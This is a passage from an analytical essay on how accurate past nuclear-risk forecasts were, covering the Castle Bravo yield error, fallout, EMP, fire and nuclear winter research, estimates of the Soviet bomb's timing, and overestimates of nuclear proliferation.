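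Bates and Chadwick, who work at Los Alamos, call this explanation false. Using the laboratory's modern computer codes, they found that reactions with lithium-7 did not contribute very significantly to Bravo's yield. They asked the Livermore laboratory to check, and Peter Rambo got similar results with Livermore's own codes.

The story was easy to believe. Bates and Chadwick confirm that physicists had not studied this reaction in detail before the test and that the early calculations treated it very crudely. One of the first journal papers to report a measurement of it appeared on 1 March 1954, the day of the explosion. Its figure for tritium production was only about a seventh of the modern value, though it covered just one of the ways in which the reaction can happen. By July, Los Alamos had an estimate more than six times as high and close to today's. The designers had been badly wrong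 about the yield, and within months physicists discovered that they had also been badly wrong about lithium-7. People naturally assumed that the second error had caused the first, and this explanation appeared in internal Los Alamos documents as well as popular histories.

Bates and Chadwick publish no numbers from their calculations and refer to an internal report for the details, so outsiders cannot judge how small the effect was. The two laboratories may also rely on some of the same data, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than two fully independent results. Still, the physicists best placed to repeat the calculation have done so, and the older explanation seems to have rested on a plausible inference from the timing.

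They speculate that the real cause may have been the designers' poor data on how materials behave under extreme conditions. They note that few documents from the time explain how anyone resolved the discrepancy, and they write that the true reason "may never be fully understood".

This weakens the lesson that writers usually draw from Bravo. If lithium-7 had caused the error, Bravo would be a clear example of a missing mechanism, and the remedy would be to search harder for such omissions. If the cause was rough inputs, the designers may have included all the right processes and still been off by a factor of two or more. Wider ranges, or an upper limit like the one Ogle used, would then have helped them much more than a longer list of possible reactions.

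The error is just as large whatever caused it, so Bravo remains a good example of a serious calculation by capable people that turned out badly wrong, which is how Ord and colleagues use it. But it should no longer count as evidence of how often experts overlook a mechanism. It also gives some reason to doubt neat explanations of other famous failures, since the accepted explanation of Bravo lasted seventy years among people who could have tested it.

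### How big could a hydrogen bomb get?

In 1949 the General Advisory Committee estimated that a hydrogen bomb carried by aircraft would be some hundreds of times as powerful as existing bombs. If an existing bomb yielded 20 kilotons, even 900 times that would be 18 megatons.

Some designers wanted to build much larger bombs. In July 1954, two months after Castle ended, Teller told the committee that Livermore was working on a device that would yield 10,000 megatons, about 670 times the yield of Bravo. The United States never built it.

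The largest nuclear explosion so far was a 50-megaton bomb that the Soviet Union tested in October 1961. Its designers had planned for 100 megatons but reduced the yield, mainly to limit fallout. Because an aircraft dropped the bomb, the committee's estimate was too low by a factor of almost three, even on the most generous reading. The committee was right, as far as anyone has tested, that physics sets no obvious limit on yield.

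A forecaster who extrapolated the trend would have done much worse. The largest yield grew about 420-fold in just over seven years, from Trinity to Ivy Mike. At that rate, it would have reached nearly 18,000 megatons by October 1961. The actual figure was 50 megatons, which gives an error ratio of about 0.003. Teller's proposal suggests that some designers thought such yields were feasible, so the growth probably did not stop for lack of ideas.

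Military usefulness was a better guide to how large weapons would be. Kunkle and Ristvet describe weapons of tens of megatons as "a passing fad". They think the committee was right that such weapons had no valid military purpose, but that its opponent Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, was right that fusion technology would matter. Later weapons used fusion at much lower yields. Engineers based one bomb on the Bravo device, for instance, but designed it for only 4 megatons. A 1956 test yielded 4.5 megatons, so the forecast was also much closer by then.

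The most powerful weapon the United States ever deployed, around 1960, had a yield of about 25 megatons. Most warheads on its long-range missiles today have yields of roughly 100 to 500 kilotons. One reason is that the area a blast damages grows more slowly than its energy. A 50-megaton bomb has a hundred times the energy of a 500-kiloton warhead but damages only about 22 times the area. Twenty-two of the smaller warheads therefore cover the same area with 11 megatons in total, and an attacker can aim them at different places. They are also light enough for one missile to carry several.

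Accuracy mattered even more for weapons aimed at a single hardened target, such as a missile silo. By the same geometry, a warhead that lands half as far from its target needs only an eighth of the energy to do the same damage, and one that lands a tenth as far away needs only a thousandth. The huge bombs of the 1950s made up for the chance of missing by miles, so military planners had less reason to want them as guidance improved.

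Very large bombs also became almost impossible to test. Public anger over Bravo's fallout contributed to the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. The United States could still test underground, but its largest underground explosion, in 1971, yielded only about 5 megatons. No one knows whether Teller's 10,000-megaton device would have worked or fizzled like Koon.

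## What nuclear war would do: fallout, fire and cooling

Even if planners had forecast yield perfectly, they would still have been unsure how many people a nuclear war would kill. Their early estimates relied mainly on blast, along with burns and radiation near the explosion. Later tests and calculations drew attention to fallout far downwind, an electromagnetic pulse, large fires and a colder climate. Scientists had known something about most of these effects before they learned how large they could be, and they still disagree about the effect on climate.

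### Fallout from Bravo

Fallout is the radioactive material that drops back to the ground after a nuclear explosion. American scientists had known about it since the Trinity test in 1945, which scattered radioactive dust over ranches in New Mexico and burned the backs of cattle. In 1949 the majority of the General Advisory Committee was alarmed about the radioactivity that a few hydrogen bombs might spread around the world.

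Even so, many planners thought that Ivy Mike, the hydrogen bomb test of 1952, had produced very little fallout. Wellerstein (2013) explains in *Castle Bravo revisited* that it had produced a lot, but the wind carried it over open sea and the only monitoring seems to have been on islands, which is apparently why the planners missed it.

In March 1954 Bravo's fallout reached inhabited islands more than a hundred miles downwind. It also fell on a Japanese fishing boat outside the area the United States had declared dangerous, and one of the 23 crew members died that September. Bravo's unexpectedly high yield explains only part of the contamination. Most fallout comes from fission, which supplied about 10 of Bravo's 15 megatons, or 400 times the energy of the Trinity bomb. At the forecast yield of 6 megatons, with the same share of fission, it would still have supplied 160 times Trinity's energy.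 The bomb also exploded on a coral reef, and coral breaks into particles heavy enough to fall while still highly radioactive.

Total yield is therefore a poor guide to fallout. The 50-megaton Soviet bomb of 1961 got only 3% of its energy from fission, so it created about a seventh as much fission debris as Bravo, and its fireball never touched the ground. Fallout was also hard to measure afterwards. According to the official history that Wellerstein quotes, the best-known map of Bravo's plume is wrong. Three other maps show the fallout reaching about 50 to 100 miles farther.

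### The pulse from Starfish Prime

Gamma rays from a nuclear explosion knock electrons out of air molecules, and the moving electrons emit a burst of radio energy called an *electromagnetic pulse*. Enrico Fermi expected electrical interference at the Trinity test, and the staff shielded their instruments. But physicists did not yet know how strong the pulse from an explosion above the atmosphere would be.

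On 9 July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb, Starfish Prime, about 400 kilometres above the Pacific. Its electromagnetic pulse was so much stronger than expected that it drove many instruments off scale. In Hawaii, about 1,450 kilometres away, some 300 streetlights went out and burglar alarms went off. In *Did High-Altitude EMP Cause the Hawaiian Streetlight Incident?*, Charles Vittitoe (1989) of Sandia National Laboratories found the failures consistent with the pulse.

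Conrad Longmire, a physicist at Los Alamos, worked out the missing mechanism after the test. Gamma rays from an explosion at very high altitude knock electrons free across a broad layer of air below it. The Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths in unison, so their signals add up to one powerful pulse. The explosion also trapped electrons in orbit around the Earth, and over the following months these damaged several satellites, including Telstar, an early communications satellite launched the day after the test.

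The harm on the ground was slight, partly because the electrical equipment of 1962 was fairly robust. Modern electronics are more sensitive, and nobody has exploded a nuclear weapon at such a height since then, so engineers have to estimate the damage from simulators, calculations and a few old tests.

### Why planners left out fire

It was clear after Hamburg and Tokyo that bombing could start large fires, and the Hiroshima bomb caused a firestorm that burned about 11 square kilometres. Yet Lynn Eden argues in *Whole World on Fire* (2004) that US war planners left fire out of their damage estimates for about half a century. She estimates that for weapons of 100 kilotons or more, fire would destroy an area two to five times as large as blast would.

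Fire matters more for larger bombs because the range of heat grows faster with yield than the range of blast. In clear air, the distance at which the flash can ignite a given material grows roughly with the square root of the yield, while the radius of blast damage grows with the cube root. A one-megaton bomb would expose about 67 times as much area to igniting heat as Hiroshima's 15-kiloton bomb, but its blast would damage only about 16 times as much. Haze and cloud reduce the difference.

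Eden traces the omission of fire to the Second World War, when American planners chose individual factories as targets and hired engineers to calculate how explosives would damage them. Similar experts prepared the nuclear estimates. Governments paid them to study blast, so they got better at predicting it, and fire seemed too unpredictable by comparison. By the early 1990s a group under the physicist Harold Brode had developed a way to include fire, but the military decided not to use it.

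The planners' objection has some merit. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress requested, notes that a blast wave can put out flames but also leave smouldering rubble that starts larger fires. Nobody knows how well firefighters would cope.

A planner who wants to be sure of destroying a factory can safely leave fire out of the damage estimate, since fire only adds damage, although this may mean assigning more warheads than necessary. But anyone who uses the same figures to estimate deaths will get too low a number.

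### From burning cities to lost harvests

Planners who ignored fire also had no reason to think about smoke. In 1975 the US National Academy of Sciences reviewed the worldwide effects of a large nuclear war and considered dust and damage to the ozone layer, but not smoke. The atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks added smoke to the analysis in 1982. Superinteressante's *O que é inverno nuclear?* recounts their calculation that fires over a million square kilometres of forest would produce 200 to 400 million tonnes of smoke. Spread over the northern hemisphere, it would absorb between 50% and 99% of the sunlight at noon.

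A year later a group that included the astronomer Carl Sagan called the resulting cold *nuclear winter*. In the theory, warheads set cities on fire, and the fires produce soot, or black carbon. The hottest fires may carry the soot above the rain clouds to the stratosphere, the layer of air that begins roughly 10 to 15 kilometres up. Sunlight then heats the black particles and the air around them, which makes them rise farther.

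The height the soot reaches matters because rain removes soot from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, while soot in the stratosphere can stay for years. After one year, practically no soot is left if its average lifetime is a week, but 82% is left if the average is five years.

The share of direct sunlight that gets through a layer of soot is

e<sup>−km</sup>

where m is the mass of soot above each square metre of ground and k is the area of light that each gram absorbs, roughly 5 square metres. Spread evenly around the Earth, 5 million tonnes of soot amounts to only a hundredth of a gram per square metre, and it would absorb about 5% of the light from an overhead sun. With 150 million tonnes the figure is about 77%. Thirty times as much soot therefore causes only about fifteen times as much darkening, because there is less and less light left to absorb. Real particles clump together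 and fall out, so detailed models give less darkening than this.

With less sunlight, the land cools quickly and the oceans more slowly. Less water evaporates, so less rain falls. Even a few degrees of cooling can ruin a harvest if it shortens the growing season or brings a summer frost.

### The 1983 forecast and its revision

In December 1983, Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Sagan published *Nuclear Winter*, a study known as TTAPS after their initials. In several scenarios for a war of thousands of megatons, they predicted that temperatures on land would fall to between −15 and −25 °C. They also found that even 100 megatons, if exploded over major cities, might cause freezing weather in summer.

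Their model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, with no winds, seasons or oceans. They knew this exaggerated the cooling, and estimated that heat from the oceans would reduce it by about 30% in continental interiors and 70% on the coasts.

Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider reported milder results from a three-dimensional model in *Nuclear Winter Reappraised* (1986). In their simulations, the oceans supplied heat, winds spread the smoke unevenly and rain removed much of it. Summer cooling in the northern mid-latitudes was roughly 10 °C, compared with about 35 °C in the main TTAPS case. Thompson and Schneider judged the first apocalyptic conclusions extremely unlikely but still expected the cooling to threaten food supplies far from the war.

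*Nuclear winter revisited with a modern climate model* (Alan Robock, Luke Oman and Georgiy Stenchikov, 2007) used a model that represented the upper atmosphere much better than those of the 1980s could. In its simulation, 150 million tonnes of soot cooled the world by 7 to 8 °C on average, and the world was still about 4 °C colder after a decade. The sudden deep freeze predicted in 1983 was probably too severe, but early researchers also underestimated how long the cold would last.

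### Were the Kuwait oil fires a fair test?

In January 1991, during the Gulf War, Sagan warned that smoke from burning Kuwaiti oil wells could rise into the upper atmosphere and damage harvests across much of South Asia. Fred Singer, an atmospheric physicist who debated him on television, expected that the smoke would stay low and that rain would remove it within days.

Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 Kuwaiti oil wells. Sagan later admitted his error in *The Demon-Haunted World*. He wrote that it had been pitch black at noon over the Persian Gulf and that temperatures there had fallen by 4 to 6 °C, but that little smoke had reached the stratosphere and Asia had escaped the effects. *Airborne Studies of the Smoke from the Kuwait Oil Fires* (Peter Hobbs and Lawrence Radke, 1992) found that there was less smoke than expected, and that it was paler, stayed lower and left the air sooner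 than expected.

This was a fair test of Sagan's prediction about Kuwait, which failed, but a much weaker test of nuclear winter. Hobbs and Radke measured about 3,400 tonnes of soot a day. At that rate, the wells would have needed four years to produce 5 million tonnes. Separate burning wells also behave differently from a city where many fires merge and drive a single column of hot air upwards.

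But forecasts of nuclear winter depend on the amount, colour, height and lifetime of the smoke, the same quantities that Sagan misjudged. His error is a reason to distrust confident guesses about them, though it does not refute the theory.

Forest fires have since provided better evidence that sunlight can lift smoke that has already reached the edge of the stratosphere. Pengfei Yu, Toon and colleagues (2019) report in *Black carbon lofts wildfire smoke high into the stratosphere* that smoke from fires in British Columbia in 2017 rose from about 12 to 23 kilometres within two months. The smoke also disappeared sooner than a standard model predicted, apparently because chemical reactions destroyed some of its organic material. However, forest smoke contains little black carbon, and these fires do not show how high a burning city would initially send its smoke.

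### How much soot, and how high?

The main recent dispute concerns a war in which India and Pakistan explode 100 bombs of 15 kilotons each. Robock, Toon and their colleagues estimated in 2007 that such a war would put about 5 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere and cool the Earth by more than 1 °C.

Jon Reisner and colleagues (2018), mostly at Los Alamos, tested this in *Climate Impact of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*. When they placed 5 million tonnes of soot at heights of about 9 to 13 kilometres, their climate model gave results similar to Robock's. They then simulated the explosions and the fires, which produced 3.7 million tonnes of soot. The vast majority of it stayed below about 12 kilometres, where weather would remove it. None of these simulations produced a nuclear winter.

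Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen replied that Reisner's team had modelled its fires on a suburban part of Atlanta, which has far less to burn than a dense South Asian city. Reisner's team answered that extra fuel would not necessarily burn, especially under rubble or where the fire was short of oxygen.

Two other studies help explain the difference. In *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, Benjamin Wagman and colleagues (2020) at Livermore found that the outcome depended heavily on how intensely the fires burned. Intense fires could send up enough soot to cool the climate for several years, while soot from weaker fires washed out quickly. In *Latent Heating Is Required for Firestorm Plumes to Reach the Stratosphere*, Nathaniel Tarshish and David Romps (2022) found that smoke needs the heat released by condensing water vapour to rise that high. A simulation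 that leaves out this moisture will keep the smoke too low. The National Academies' committee found that most current models of rising smoke cannot represent moisture and clouds properly.

The amount of soot that reaches the stratosphere is the product of five uncertain quantities: the area burned, the fuel on each square metre, the share of it that burns, the soot from each kilogram burned and the share of the soot that rises high enough. Suppose each estimate is typically wrong by a factor of two in either direction. If the errors are independent, the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 4.7, so a central estimate of 5 million tonnes would have a typical range of about 1 to 24 million. The true range may be wider because the errors are probably related. For example, denser fuel makes more soot and also a hotter fire that lifts it higher.

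Newer climate studies often assume the amount of soot. *Un conflicto nuclear en la frontera entre Ucrania y Rusia* (Piacente, 2026) describes a University of Exeter study that assumes a war on that border would put 5 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. It finds that the northern hemisphere would be about 1 °C colder in the first year and that disruption would last about six years. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) uses existing simulations with 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot to estimate deaths from skin cancer. Such studies can show what else the soot would do, but their agreement is not evidence that a war would produce that much soot.

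### Estimates of famine

In *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock production* (2022), Lili Xia, Robock and colleagues used the climate results in models of crops and fisheries to estimate how many people would have no food at the end of the second year. The table gives three of their six cases.

| Soot (million tonnes) | War assumed | Direct deaths (millions) | People without food (millions) |
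|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | India–Pakistan, 100 warheads of 15 kilotons | 27 | 255 |
| 37 | India–Pakistan, 250 warheads of 100 kilotons | 127 | 2,081 |
| 150 | US–Russia, 4,400 warheads of 100 kilotons | 360 | 5,341 |

Xia and colleagues assumed that international trade in food would stop and that farmers would not switch crops, which raises their estimates of deaths. But they assumed that each country would share its food to keep as many people alive as possible, whereas in a real famine food would probably go to waste or to people who could pay for it. They also left out shortages of fuel and fertiliser. These last two choices lower the estimates, and nobody knows whether they outweigh the first two.

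The largest case also depends on how many warheads the two sides would use. The National Academies' committee proposed that future studies assume 2,000 in a large war, and it considered using about half an arsenal more likely than using all of it. If soot is proportional to the number of warheads, 2,000 would produce about 68 million tonnes instead of 150 million. By the simple formula above, that much soot would still absorb about half of the direct sunlight. The amount of soot also depends on the targets, because a warhead that hits a missile silo in open country burns much less than one that hits a city.

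### Two official reviews

The National Academies' committee found that uncertainty grows with every step from the explosions to the effects on society, and is greatest for the fires, their smoke and human behaviour. Its main recommendation was a programme in which different groups run their models on the same inputs, as climate scientists already do. The committee did no modelling of its own and did not estimate the effects of particular wars, and fallout was outside its remit.

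Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, points out that the committee largely avoided saying which side was more credible. He argues that since the 1980s university scientists have predicted severe cooling and weapons laboratories have doubted it, and he suspects that the laboratories' interest in nuclear weapons has influenced their judgement. That suspicion is a reason to want independent checks, but it does not show which simulations are wrong. The Livermore study also fits the pattern poorly, because it found that intense fires could cause lasting cooling.

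A United Nations panel is now preparing the first UN study of the effects of nuclear war since 1988. According to Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war*, France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against creating the panel, China voted in favour and the United States abstained. The panel has 21 members and a deadline in 2027, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*.

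The panel first met in September 2025 and divided its work among three groups. One studies the physical effects, including fire and climate, another the direct effects on people and ecosystems, and the third the effects on economies and governments, as Cetto told the General Assembly's disarmament committee in *Briefing by Prof. Ana María Cetto* (2025). The panel consulted governments and outside experts in New York in April 2026 (Human Rights Now, *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II*, 2026). That November, Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) described the panel's work as still under way.

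### Why the limit remains unsettled

Physicists could rule out the ignition of the atmosphere by choosing inputs that exaggerated the danger and showing that the reaction still died out. The same method does not work for nuclear winter. Pessimistic assumptions about fuel and smoke lead to forecasts of global famine and optimistic ones to forecasts of little lasting cooling, so neither side can settle the dispute with an upper bound.

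Researchers cannot test the effects of burning a hundred cities, but smaller experiments, few of which have been done, could narrow the range of estimates. According to CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), the announcement of a lecture by Toon at Stanford University, no measurements exist of smoke from burning buildings. Satellite data on buildings could improve the estimates of fuel, and flights through wildfire smoke could show how it rises. Toon complains that no federal agency has set up a research programme in forty years. Even excellent measurements would not show which targets leaders would choose or whether countries would share food.

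A government can take the risk into account before the dispute is settled. Suppose an official thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the smaller war between India and Pakistan would put 5 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, and ignores any harm from smaller amounts. Using Xia and colleagues' figures, the official should expect about 51 million deaths from hunger on average, nearly twice the 27 million from the explosions.

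## When weapons would arrive and how many states would have them

The danger of nuclear war also depends on which states have the weapons. From 1945, American officials tried to forecast when the Soviet Union would build an atomic bomb, whether missiles could carry bombs between continents, and how many other countries would get nuclear weapons. They expected the Soviet bomb years later than it came. In 1963, President John F. Kennedy warned that there might be two to four times as many nuclear states in the 1970s as there turned out to be.

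### The Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, just over four years after the American Trinity test. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the American bomb project, had predicted that the Soviets would need 20 years, and President Harry Truman thought they would never build one, according to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*. But in September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw the project's science, had told the Secretary of War that a country with good scientific resources could reach the American position of that time in three or four years.

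The intelligence agencies' estimates fell in between. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the forecasts of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and its predecessor.

| Date of estimate | Forecast for the first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|
| October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 1947 | Doubtful before 1953, almost certainly not before 1951 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
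| 24 August 1949 | The same |

As US analysts learned more about the Soviet nuclear program, their estimates of when it would produce a bomb became more precise but less accurate. Burr reports in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* that three weeks after the test, they still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date.

The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, later denied that the test had surprised the agency, saying that its estimate was off by only a "few months" (National Security Archive). That is roughly the gap between the test and mid-1950, which the CIA had called the earliest date at which a Soviet bomb was "remotely possible", in a memorandum reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*. The error was nearly four years when measured from the date the CIA considered most probable.

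Most of this error came from assuming that the Soviets were short of uranium. The United States and Britain controlled almost all the known high-grade ore, which was at least 50% uranium, while Soviet ore often contained only 1 or 2%. The analysts took their figures for Soviet reserves from prewar geological surveys and did not know that by 1946 the Soviets were mining usable deposits in the Urals.

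The analysts had evidence against the old surveys of Soviet ore. In January 1947 an informant reported that a chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. The only use for so much pure calcium was to extract uranium metal from ore, and 30 tons was enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium. By June the analysts had worked out that the shipments implied two large reactors for making plutonium. But they trusted the surveys over the shipments and concluded that the Soviets did not have enough ore to run the reactors.

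The same June report set January 1950 as the "absolute lower limit" for a Soviet bomb. The analysts assumed that the Soviets had just reached the stage the Americans had reached in December 1942, when their first reactor started, and would advance as fast as the Americans had. The United States took about 31 months to get from that reactor to the Trinity test, and 31 months after June 1947 is January 1950.

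The American interval between first reactor and first bomb test matched the Soviet one almost exactly, although Steury criticises the use of American experience as a timetable. Soviet physicists started their first reactor in December 1946 and tested a bomb 32 months later. The analysts' worst-case date fell only four months after the actual test, because they dated the start of the interval too late. Their most probable date was much further off because they expected shortages of ore and equipment to make the Soviets much slower than the Americans.

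The analysts also believed, as late as July 1950, that the Soviets had gained nothing by spying on the American project. In fact, the first Soviet bomb was a close copy of the American plutonium bomb. Espionage may explain how a country devastated by war kept up with the American schedule, but it could not supply uranium. Even if the analysts had known about the spying, they could still have predicted mid-1953, because they thought the lack of good ore cancelled any such advantage.

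Better evidence did not always improve forecasts. A joint committee of American agencies obtained definite proof that the Soviets were making heavy water, which some reactors use to slow neutrons. According to a document from the National Security Archive, the committee calculated that the Soviets could not have enough plutonium for a bomb before mid-1951 if they used only heavy-water reactors. But the plutonium for the 1949 bomb came from a reactor that used graphite instead, so the committee's limit did not apply.

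### Bush and the intercontinental missile

Bush had judged the timing of the Soviet bomb fairly well in 1944, but people remember him for a forecast about missiles. In December 1945 he told a Senate committee that a rocket that could carry an atomic bomb 3,000 miles and land precisely on a city was "impossible for many years", and that he wanted the public to stop thinking about such weapons. In August 1957 the Soviet Union flew an intercontinental missile, the R-7, more than 3,000 miles across Siberia.

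Twelve years may well count as "many", so Bush's claim about feasibility was too vague to be clearly false. His advice to ignore the weapon was worse than the forecast, because a country that starts work only after such a missile exists will be years behind.

In his 1949 book *Modern Arms and Free Men*, Bush relied more on cost and accuracy. He argued that long-range missiles would be a ruinously expensive way to deliver ordinary explosives. Atomic bombs were scarce and costly, so he thought nobody would put them on an unreliable missile that was likely to miss.

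The argument about ordinary explosives has held up well, since states have built intercontinental missiles almost entirely for nuclear warheads. His argument about atomic bombs failed because bombs became plentiful and far more powerful. In his memoir *In War and Peace*, Stever (2002), an engineer who advised the Air Force, recalls that accuracy seemed much less important once the Soviets had the bomb, because a miss of "even a few tens of miles" might be good enough. That distance is too large even for a hydrogen bomb. Blast radius grows with the cube root of yield, so if a 20-kiloton bomb wrecks buildings within a mile, Bravo's 15 megatons would wreck them within only about nine miles.

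Nine miles was still enough to reduce the accuracy engineers had to achieve. Early in 1954 an advisory panel recommended that the Air Force accept misses of two or three miles instead of 1,500 feet, and in March the Air Force gave the missile high priority. Bush was roughly right that early missiles would be inaccurate, but his forecast left out the hydrogen bomb, which made less accurate missiles useful.

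Many military leaders shared his doubts. The Air Force's predecessor cancelled a ballistic missile project in 1947, partly because carrying heavy weapons 5,000 miles by missile seemed impractical (Spaceline's *History of Rocketry Chapter 6*). But General Henry Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces, had predicted missiles that could hit a target a mile square anywhere in the world, according to Scientific American's *Wanted* (1945).

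After the R-7 flew, American forecasters overcorrected. Yusuf (2009), in *Predicting Proliferation*, reports that an intelligence estimate of December 1957 gave the Soviets up to 500 intercontinental missiles by mid-1961. They had four. In the late 1960s, some estimates allowed for as many as 7,000 Soviet anti-missile launchers, but the Soviets built about 100.

### Kennedy's 15 to 25 nuclear states

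In March 1963 a reporter asked Kennedy whether he still hoped for a treaty banning nuclear tests. He replied that "unless we are successful", there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 instead of 4, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He also said a president in the 1970s might face 15, 20 or 25 (Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*). Yusuf describes these figures as counts of new nuclear states, but Kennedy was giving totals.

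By 1975 at most seven states had nuclear weapons. China had tested a bomb in 1964, India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974, and Israel had probably built weapons without announcing them. Dividing seven by the forecast of 15 or 20 gives an error ratio of 0.47 or 0.35. In *The Oracles of Proliferation*, Pelopidas (2011) counted nine nuclear states, which is still the usual figure.

Kennedy was less careful as a candidate in 1960. He cited "indications" that 10, 15 or 20 nations would have "a nuclear capacity" by the end of 1964, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation* (2003). Five nations had nuclear weapons by then, though "capacity" could also mean the ability to build them.

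Much of the overestimate came from treating the ability to build a bomb as a decision to build it. In 1960 the British politician Denis Healey wrote that no country able to build a bomb had yet resisted the temptation. His sample was very small, since only four countries had tested one, and he may already have been wrong. Two British writers, Leonard Beaton and John Maddox, judged in 1962 that Canada, which had not built a bomb, had been able to since 1957.

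A month before Kennedy's press conference, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, sent him a memorandum naming eight countries that might get the bomb within ten years: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. McNamara also rated each country's motivation. He rated China's "high" and Israel's "moderate to high", above the other six, and only those two acquired weapons within the decade. His ratings were therefore much more useful than the list, but Kennedy left them out when he spoke to the public.

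### How typical was the overestimate?

Yusuf reviewed six decades of forecasts and found that they consistently overstated how many states would acquire nuclear weapons, and that independent experts did so more than intelligence agencies. The table compares some of the forecasts he reports with what happened.

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| McNamara, 1963: eight new nuclear states within ten years | Two |
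| US intelligence, 1966: only India in a position to build a bomb in the next several years | India tested a device in 1974 |
| Beaton, 1966: potentially 32 nuclear states by 1995 | Seven or eight |
| CIA, 1975: ten more countries with the potential and the incentive | Two, Pakistan and South Africa |

Beaton had been fairly optimistic in 1962 but changed his mind after China's test. None of the 16 countries he expected to join the nuclear powers last, including Greece, Mexico and Finland, ever built a bomb.

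Yusuf adds that every country that built a nuclear weapon had appeared on lists of suspects. This record is less impressive because the lists were long. The CIA's 1975 list of ten countries also left out North Korea, which tested a bomb in 2006.

Forecasts about individual countries were sometimes too early and sometimes too late. American analysts expected the Soviet bomb later than it came, and in 1962 they thought China's first test might be delayed until several years after 1963. *Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference paper on American intelligence, reports that analysts overestimated the progress of some weapons programmes and underestimated that of others.

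*Separating isotope facts from fallacies* compares American, British and West German assessments of India and Argentina. It notes that earlier research mostly found overestimates, but in these two cases the agencies did not habitually exaggerate unless they expected an arms race. British intelligence predicted in 1969 that India would not develop a nuclear capability within five years. India's test came five years and four months later, so the forecast was correct by only four months.

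Pelopidas reports that, on the most pessimistic count, 39 states had at some time engaged in nuclear activities that might lead to a weapon. Ten succeeded, or about one in four, and 28 gave up. Nobody could have known this base rate in 1963, but a forecaster today needs a good reason to assume instead that most interested states will get the bomb.

Pelopidas also argues that experts remember the states that surprised them by building weapons and forget those that surprised them by stopping. South Africa dismantled its arsenal in the early 1990s, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory by 1996.

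### Can a warning prevent what it predicts?

Kennedy's prediction may have proved wrong because people acted on his warning. Scientific American's *JFK, nuclear weapons and the 1963 Peace Speech* acknowledges that it did not come true and credits the Non-Proliferation Treaty with deterring new nuclear states. Under this treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Pelopidas calls a warning that is supposed to prevent what it predicts a "self-denying prophecy."

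A hypothetical example shows how much this defence can excuse. Suppose a warning has a 50% chance of being sound. If it is sound, the bad outcome has a 90% chance of happening without action and a 30% chance with it. If it is unsound, the chance is 10% either way. When the bad outcome does not happen, the probability that the warning was sound falls to 10% if nobody acted, but only to 44% if people did. Effective action therefore greatly weakens the evidence against the warning, but the good outcome is still not evidence that the warning was right.

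Kennedy feared ten nuclear powers by 1970, and there were five or six when the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect that March. The treaty came too late to explain the gap unless governments were already holding back while diplomats negotiated it. The 1963 test ban came earlier, but it still allowed countries to test underground.

Many of the countries on the lists also had no plans for a bomb before Kennedy spoke, so his warning cannot have stopped them from building one. Beaton and Maddox assessed ten countries in 1962 and classed only China and Germany as favouring nuclear weapons. They described Canada and Japan as hostile to the idea.

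Government records could provide much better evidence for the defence. If they showed that Sweden, for example, had been about to build a bomb and stopped because of the treaty, that would be strong evidence that the treaty worked. It would support Kennedy's forecast only if the records also showed that his warning had helped to bring the treaty about. The United Nations General Assembly had already called for such an agreement in 1961.

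India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and all three have nuclear weapons. This is weak evidence that the treaty prevents states from getting the bomb, because states that do not want one give up little by signing. Members would therefore have fewer weapons even if the treaty had no effect. A fairer test would compare states that joined under pressure while they had a weapons programme with similar states that stayed out. The record of such members is mixed. Libya pursued a bomb for years as a member and then gave up, while North Korea left the treaty and built one.

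The treaty probably restrained some states after 1970, since it brought inspections and made a secret programme riskier. But the forecasts of 1963 were wrong mainly because forecasters assumed that countries would build whatever they could, and the treaty explains much less of the error.

Forecasts can also help bring about what they predict. In a chapter of *Watching the Bear*, a CIA history of its work on the Soviet Union, Raymond Garthoff writes that American estimators almost never considered that their own assessments, by changing US policy, would affect the Soviet threat. If an exaggerated estimate leads one side to build more missiles, the other side may build more in response, and the estimate starts to look accurate. Anyone who claims that a warning changed the outcome therefore has to show whether it made the predicted threat smaller or larger.

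The defence becomes untestable if people apply it to every failed warning. Someone could say that Beaton's 32 nuclear states did not appear because he had warned of them, and say the same of the CIA's ten. People could then call any warning accurate if many states built bombs and effective if few did.

Forecasters can avoid this by saying in advance what they expect with and without a policy. The title of McNamara's February 1963 memorandum, "The Diffusion of Nuclear Weapons with and without a Test Ban Agreement", describes this approach. For example, a forecast of 15 nuclear states without a treaty and 12 with one would have been wrong even after the treaty was signed, because there were only seven.

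## Biological attack, and what AI adds to the risk

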